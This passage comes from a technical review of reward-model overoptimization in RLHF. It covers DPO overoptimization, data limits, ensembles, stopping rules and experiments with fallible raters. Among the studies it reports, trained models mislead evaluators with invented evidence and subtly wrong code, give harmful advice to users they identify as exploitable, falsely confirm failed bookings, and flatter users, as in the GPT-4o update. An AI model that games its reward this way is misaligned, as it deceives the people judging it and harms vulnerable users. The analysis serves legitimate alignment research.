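The same thing could happen across a whole training run with Rater A. Suppose the gold model matched her judgments perfectly, rater-pleasing answers started at 1 per cent on every prompt, and training reached the optimum at a β of 0.1. On her difficult prompts, the gold reward would rise while true value, as judged by a well-informed rater, fell. Across all prompts, the average gold reward would rise by about 0.10 and average true value would fall by about 0.19. Weakening the penalty further would raise the gold reward a little more. The gold reward curve would never turn down, because her reward model would match her preferences exactly.

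Testing with a second reward model doesn't solve this if both models learn from the same raters. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. Anthropic then optimized a policy against one model and scored it with both. A gap between the scores would expose errors specific to the first model, but not a bias the raters shared, because that bias would be in both halves of the data.

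Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that a judge trained on the same preferences as a policy can overestimate the quality of its answers. They trained policies on human comparisons and evaluated them with both a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not learned from them. PaLM 2's judgments showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse than the reward model's did. PaLM 2 could still share some biases with the human raters, so its judgments aren't a measure of truth either.

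The same problem occurred in a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to endorse almost anything users said. Lambert recounts that benchmark results looked good and users in comparison tests preferred the new version, though some expert testers felt that something was wrong. A curve based on those users' preferences would have shown an improvement, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

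### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO trains no separate reward model, but its policy implies a reward for every answer. Solving the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty for the reward gives β × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. They used DPO and two similar methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person.

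For all three methods, the win rate generally rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting policy and began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of KL divergence), fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula is right.

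Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that don't appear in the data. Suppose a dataset contains only two comparisons: answer 1 beats answer 2 in one, and loses to it in the other. If both answers start out equally likely, DPO's loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. This holds if the model gives each answer half the time, but also if it almost never gives either and nearly always gives a third answer that no rater has seen. In a small simulation, all three methods did shift probability to sequences outside the data.

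Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on comparisons predicted the win rate. Correcting for length, which DPO is known to exaggerate, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Since GPT-4 was the judge, some of the initial rise in win rate could reflect features that GPT-4 rates highly rather than better summaries.

### How much optimization the data can support

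Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with a standard deviation of σ, and a fraction p of all answers are suitable for any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can raise the average gold reward by more than

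σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms come from separate limits. A policy that stays within K nats of the starting policy can't shift a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. At best, a policy can output the highest-scoring of the roughly 2pM answers that suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons allows a gain of the same order.

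If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the data term is 8.7 nats and the largest possible gain is about 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would add 2.3 nats to the data term but raise the largest possible gain by only about 12 per cent. Increasing the KL budget beyond the data term doesn't raise the bound. The bound levels off there instead of falling, so it doesn't predict the decline.

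To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. They also reweighted the same candidates by exp(r/β), which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a straight line in √(ln M), the proposed formula, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, and a line in ln M explained 99.0 per cent. Lines in √M and M explained 80.3 and 57.1 per cent. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for taking the square root of ln M, although the square root had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

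The pattern also held with noisy labels. The researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6 per cent of them. The fits were slightly looser, and for the smallest proxy, ln M fitted a little better than its square root. The reversals were independent and fell mostly on close calls, so the labels still matched the gold model's preference more often than not, and more data can average out such errors.

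When errors are random, more data permits more optimization because it makes each estimated reward more accurate, but it doesn't reduce a bias that raters share. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: true value, a bias shared by all raters, and random error. True value and bias each have a variance of 1. The variance of the random error starts at 2 and falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data. The gold reward is the true value plus the bias. By the noise identity, the proxy's gains divide as follows.

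| Amount of data | Variance of random error | Share of proxy gain that is gold reward | Share that is true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 times | 0.2 | 91% | 45% |
| 100 times | 0.02 | 99% | 50% |

With 100 times the data, the proxy agrees with the raters almost perfectly, but only half of any improvement is real. If the bias favors worse answers strongly enough, as it does on Rater A's difficult prompts, better estimates of her preferences make the policy worse.

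Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the amount of data. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work. Their recommendation is reasonable if the gold reward is what developers want. With Rater A's labels, it could allow a budget of several nats, but an average of about 0.17 nats is enough to make her preferred answers the majority on the affected prompts if no other change to the policy uses the budget.

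### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also reduce reward-model errors by training several models and combining their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using five proxies trained on the same labels from different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the proxies. Human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75 per cent of the time, so the researchers also tested proxies trained with 25 per cent of labels flipped.

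In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, gold reward did not decline under the lowest-score and disagreement rules. Averaging did not prevent a decline when labels were noisy, since one proxy's very high score can still pull up the average. Compared with the average single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The larger benefit with noisy labels suggests that ensembles are particularly useful against random error.

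Under PPO, the two conservative rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with an ensemble, while a single proxy needed 0.2, which also considerably limited gains in the gold reward.

Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one reward model three output heads that share the rest of the network. It used a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a gold model of about 6.7 billion parameters. It reproduced the rise and fall of gold reward under ordinary PPO and found that the three heads reduced this overoptimization.

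Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They trained reward models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning on preferences. All had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining worked best. With the largest of them, best-of-n summaries beat those of the starting policy 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent for single models.

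Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. When models were trained to be helpful, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8 per cent in the preference data to roughly 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

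The lists are evidence that shared errors don't have to come from raters. About 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format, so the labels showed no obvious preference for it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can make the same error on answers far from their training data, in which case an ensemble of them would agree and give no sign of uncertainty.

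A bias in the labels is even harder for an ensemble to detect. Suppose five reward models were each trained on a separate set of 250 comparisons that Rater A made on her difficult prompts. Their estimates of her 0.85 margin would have a standard error of about 0.14, and the lowest of the five would average about 0.69. With a β of 0.1 and a starting share of 1 per cent, rater-pleasing answers become a majority once the margin exceeds 0.46, so even the lowest estimate would typically be well above the threshold. With more data, the five estimates would move closer together and the lowest would rise toward 0.85.

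### Stopping before the decline

If a KL penalty mainly determines where a run stops, developers need a way to choose the stopping point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives one for agents in small simulated environments. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in which the policy's score increases. The angle between the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward measures how much the two rewards disagree.

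At first, training can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward, which also increases the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to turn and move along it. The new direction still increases the proxy reward but may reduce the true one. In tests with randomly generated rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. That figure depends on the method used to generate the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

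The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy reward, its angle to the true reward can't exceed φ + θ. While that sum is below 90 degrees, the true reward must be increasing. Once the sum passes 90 degrees, some true reward allowed by the limit would fall, so training stops. With a θ of 30 degrees, for example, training continues only while it moves within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction.

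This rule would work well in the Rater A example. If a well-informed rater's 90:10 preference for honesty on every prompt is taken as the truth, Rater A's rewards are about 26 degrees away from it. If rater-pleasing answers start at 10 per cent on every prompt and training follows the steepest path, they rise to about 14 per cent on the difficult prompts by the time they disappear from the ones she judges well. After that, her reward can increase only if the model gives more rater-pleasing answers on the difficult prompts, and that direction is about 83 degrees from her overall rewards. Because 83 plus 26 is more than 90, training stops, with 98.6 per cent of all answers honest, compared with 90 per cent under full optimization.

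Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule avoids the decline. However, it stops training whenever the true reward might fall, even when it would have kept rising. The rule also requires the developer to know θ. The 26 degrees in the example came from comparing Rater A's preferences with those of someone better informed, and the developer could not have calculated it from any number of Rater A's labels alone.

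## Training runs with fallible raters

To find out whether training on ratings has made a model less truthful, researchers need a measure of truth that doesn't come from the raters. They need to apply it both before and after training, because the starting policy may already flatter users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, cite early work by Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues for the finding that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs and for some evidence that RLHF contributes. They consider it unclear how much of this tendency comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the pretraining data. More recent training runs have measured correctness, or harm to the user, separately from the rating.

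### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is whether an answer is correct, which usually takes experts with unlimited time to establish. The human reward is the verdict of one person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward, such as a reward model. Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments had no equivalent of the oracle reward.

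The researchers expected the policy to exploit flaws in the training reward. Because that reward imitates human judgment, they thought the same tricks might also fool people. But the policy never sees the evaluators' verdicts, so it could have learned tricks that fool only the reward model.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

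For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's evaluations of answers and arguments on this kind of task, and the other learned general preferences from 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to the rest. This reward correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

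The programming reward also fixes the reward margin Δ at exactly zero, because a correct program and a wrong program that passes the two easy tests both earn 1. Such wrong programs have a reward advantage only over programs that fail an easy test. Moya and colleagues analyzed the same situation and found that these hacks can still become more common and displace correct answers.

Wen and colleagues used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 8,525 questions and the other on 2,165 programming problems. They don't report the penalty weight or the number of PPO steps. They then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and access to the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't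 know whether an answer came from the starting policy or the trained one.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

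Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so it compares how convincing their mistakes were. Training multiplied the odds that an evaluator would approve a wrong answer by about 2.7 in both question-answering runs and 2.2 in programming. These changes are not reward margins, because evaluators judged one answer at a time and their verdicts were not used in training.

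The figures also reveal where the extra approval came from. Every approved answer is either right or wrong, and every evaluator error is either a wrong answer approved or a right answer rejected. The change in the share of answers that are both wrong and approved must therefore be

(change in approval + change in error rate − change in correctness) / 2

With the general reward model, the share of answers that were wrong and approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points, which accounts for almost all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. The same is true of programming if correctness stayed constant in the other two runs. In the task-specific run, the share of answers that were wrong and approved rose by about 11 points, while the share that were right and approved fell by about 5.

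The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the run, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Both policies invented evidence, but the trained policy's inventions were more convincing. Its arguments were consistent and included made-up statistics, while the starting policy sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. For one problem, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The starting policy's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, and its error was easy to find in a clearly separated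 function.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the oracle reward and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Wrong answers gained much less approval than under the imperfect rewards. The full effect therefore depended on what those rewards missed as well as on optimization.

### A disputed replication

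Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work and found serious problems in its code. In the question-answering runs, the policy received only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the passage.

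In most cases, the policy could only guess, and the reward model could not reliably reward correct guesses more than wrong ones, so the policy could earn reward mainly by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. The starting policy had already chosen B in 88.5 per cent of cases.

They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model. This required Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read longer texts. They also changed the prompts, for example by asking the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original run it had slipped from about 52 to about 50. The new run lasted 536 steps and used 30,000 sampled answers. The researchers retuned the KL penalty for the new model but don't report its value in their article.

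Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have been enough to stop the decline. The missing text does explain why accuracy failed to improve, since restoring it raised accuracy from near chance to 72 per cent.

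The replication also had no human evaluators, so it didn't retest the finding that people became worse at spotting errors. The new policy was still wrong 28 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers could have become more convincing even as it became more accurate. Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy would have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people. That makes the original effect less likely in their run, but accuracy and persuasiveness can rise together if the reward model gives higher scores for both.

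According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said it had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check long documents. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the passage from the reward model, though doing so left the simulated rater less informed than the human evaluators, who had the passage for three minutes. It doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy, because a model can read the passage even if a rater doesn't have time to.

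The programming result is less vulnerable to these criticisms because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the training reward came from running the programs. Still, about a third of the descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, so the size of the effect without truncation is unknown. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They question how often it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

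### Users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues studied feedback from users instead of paid raters. They simulated the users with language models and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already safety-trained chat model, in four kinds of conversation.

In the first, users described temptations such as taking drugs and rated a chatbot higher if it encouraged them. In the second, users wanted to book something but couldn't see that the booking system had failed, so they rated a false confirmation above an honest report of the error. Lang and colleagues analyzed this same kind of partial observation. In the third, users asked whether to do something risky, enjoyed it if they went ahead, and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly. In the fourth, users asked political questions that hinted at their own opinions and preferred agreement.

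The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from answers individually labeled good or bad and doesn't need comparisons between them. In each round, the chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers updated it with KTO, using the highest-rated conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

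The starting policy gave almost no harmful answers, apart from some risky advice in the third setting. But in every setting, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The trained model told a recovering heroin user that a small hit before an important evening was "a great idea", and told people that failed restaurant bookings had succeeded.

The selection step helps explain why harmful behavior spread quickly. Most runs sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round and selected a sixteenth of them as good examples. If 1 per cent of conversations contained a harmful answer, a round would have an 80 per cent chance of including at least one. If those answers always received the highest ratings, they would make up about 16 per cent of the good examples on average. Even a rare behavior can therefore spread quickly, as long as it appears in the sample.

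KTO has a parameter, also called β, that limits movement away from a reference policy. It plays a similar role to the β in the threshold formula, although KTO uses a different loss from the one behind that formula. Most runs set β to 0.1, which did not prevent the drift. If each round used the latest model as its new reference, the limit would also have weakened as training went on. The tests did not control the number of rounds or the reward margin. The margin depended largely on the prompts that told the simulated users how to rate.

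### Two per cent of users

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues also trained the chatbot in the first setting on mixed populations, in which only some simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot received notes about each user's history and character. Even when the exploitable users made up 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to give them harmful advice while still treating everyone else properly. In two almost identical conversations about anger, it praised an independent-minded user for facing the problem but told a "gullible" one that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

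The result supports the earlier analysis of Rater A. Her average margin favored honesty, but a policy could still exploit her errors if it recognized the prompts where she made them. The result doesn't establish 2 per cent as a threshold, because the share of exploitable users needed depends on how easily the model can recognize them and on how many it meets in training.

In further tests where half of the users were exploitable, the model could also learn whom to target without explicit notes. It used subtle differences in users' first messages, or their replies when the first messages gave no clue, though it had slightly more trouble in some of these cases. Paid raters are harder to target individually because a model normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, but it can still learn tactics that work on most raters.

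These experiments show what training can do with exploitable feedback, but not how often real users give such feedback. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems and designed the simulated users to be exploitable. They ruled out testing with real users because it would be costly and possibly unethical.

### Safety data and filters

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data, including comparisons from hh-rlhf, into every round. Even at 75 per cent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior. One likely reason is that examples of good conduct in other conversations don't change the reward for harmful advice where users approve of it.

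The safety data did improve the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the models look safer than they were. The tests were also poor at detecting harmful models. Several scored about the same as the starting policy, and the one trained with 2 per cent exploitable users was indistinguishable from it. A test that lacks the cues for exploitable users does not trigger the harmful behaviour.

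The second remedy was to filter the conversations before each update. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed those it classified as harmful, however highly users had rated them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version worked best everywhere.

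In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. When the system failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model did not mention the error and suggested that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring. Users still rated this above an admission of failure, and the filter did not catch it, so the model was still rewarded for it.

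A filter can fail even when it catches most of the harmful material. In the conversations about temptations and politics, the filter removed much of this material, but the models still learned to behave badly from the borderline cases that remained.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has given two accounts of why its April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

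OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It considers the added reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

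OpenAI's description gives no margins or KL figures, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the original reward scored honest answers 0.5 higher than flattering ones, a margin of −0.5 for flattery, and three changes each raised that margin by 0.2. Suppose also that 10 per cent of answers were flattering at the start and that β was 0.05.

| Changes included | Margin Δ | Flattering answers at the optimum |
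|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | under 0.1% |
| One | −0.3 | under 0.1% |
| Two | −0.1 | 1.5% |
| All three | +0.1 | 45% |

A developer who tested the changes one at a time or in pairs would see flattery become rarer than in the starting policy, but all three together would make it more than four times as common as at the start. The example assumes that the effects add up and that training reaches the optimum. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't establish how much each change contributed.

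The GPT-4o update resembles Williams and colleagues' experiments in that users rated the model they were talking to. A model with access to memories of a user also has more information about what that user likes. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users, and the company was concerned about sycophancy in general.

### What the runs report

The margin can't be calculated from the amount of drift alone. At the penalized optimum, a rise from 1 to 90 per cent of answers could result from a margin of 0.68 with a β of 0.1, or a margin of 0.07 with a β of 0.01. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of β or a direct measurement of the margin, such as the reward gaps that Shapira and colleagues calculated before their best-of-n test. Developers could estimate p₀ by sampling answers before training begins.

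The main comparisons in the runs below varied the reward, the text available to the models or the share of exploitable users, so they provide more evidence about rater error than about the KL penalty or the length of training. Blank cells mean the source gives no figure.

| Run | Source of rater error | Δ | p₀ | β | Training length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, questions, task-specific reward | Reward model can't see the passage | | | | 8,525 questions | Approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% |
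| Wen and colleagues, questions, general reward | Reward model can't see the passage | | | | 8,525 questions | Approval of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70% |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Reward checks only two easy tests | 0, by design | | | 2,165 problems | Approval of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48% |
| Chandna and colleagues, questions, general reward | Errors that remain with the passage visible | | | | 536 steps, 30,000 answers | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; no human evaluation |
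| Williams and colleagues, all users exploitable | Users reward validation, false confirmations and agreement | | Close to 0, except for some risky advice | 0.1 in most runs (KTO) | Until ratings stopped rising | Harmful behavior within a few rounds |
| Williams and colleagues, 2% of users exploitable | A recognizable minority rewards harmful advice | | Close to 0 | 0.1 in most runs (KTO) | Until ratings stopped rising | Harmful advice aimed at that minority |
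| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | | | | | Increased sycophancy; update withdrawn |
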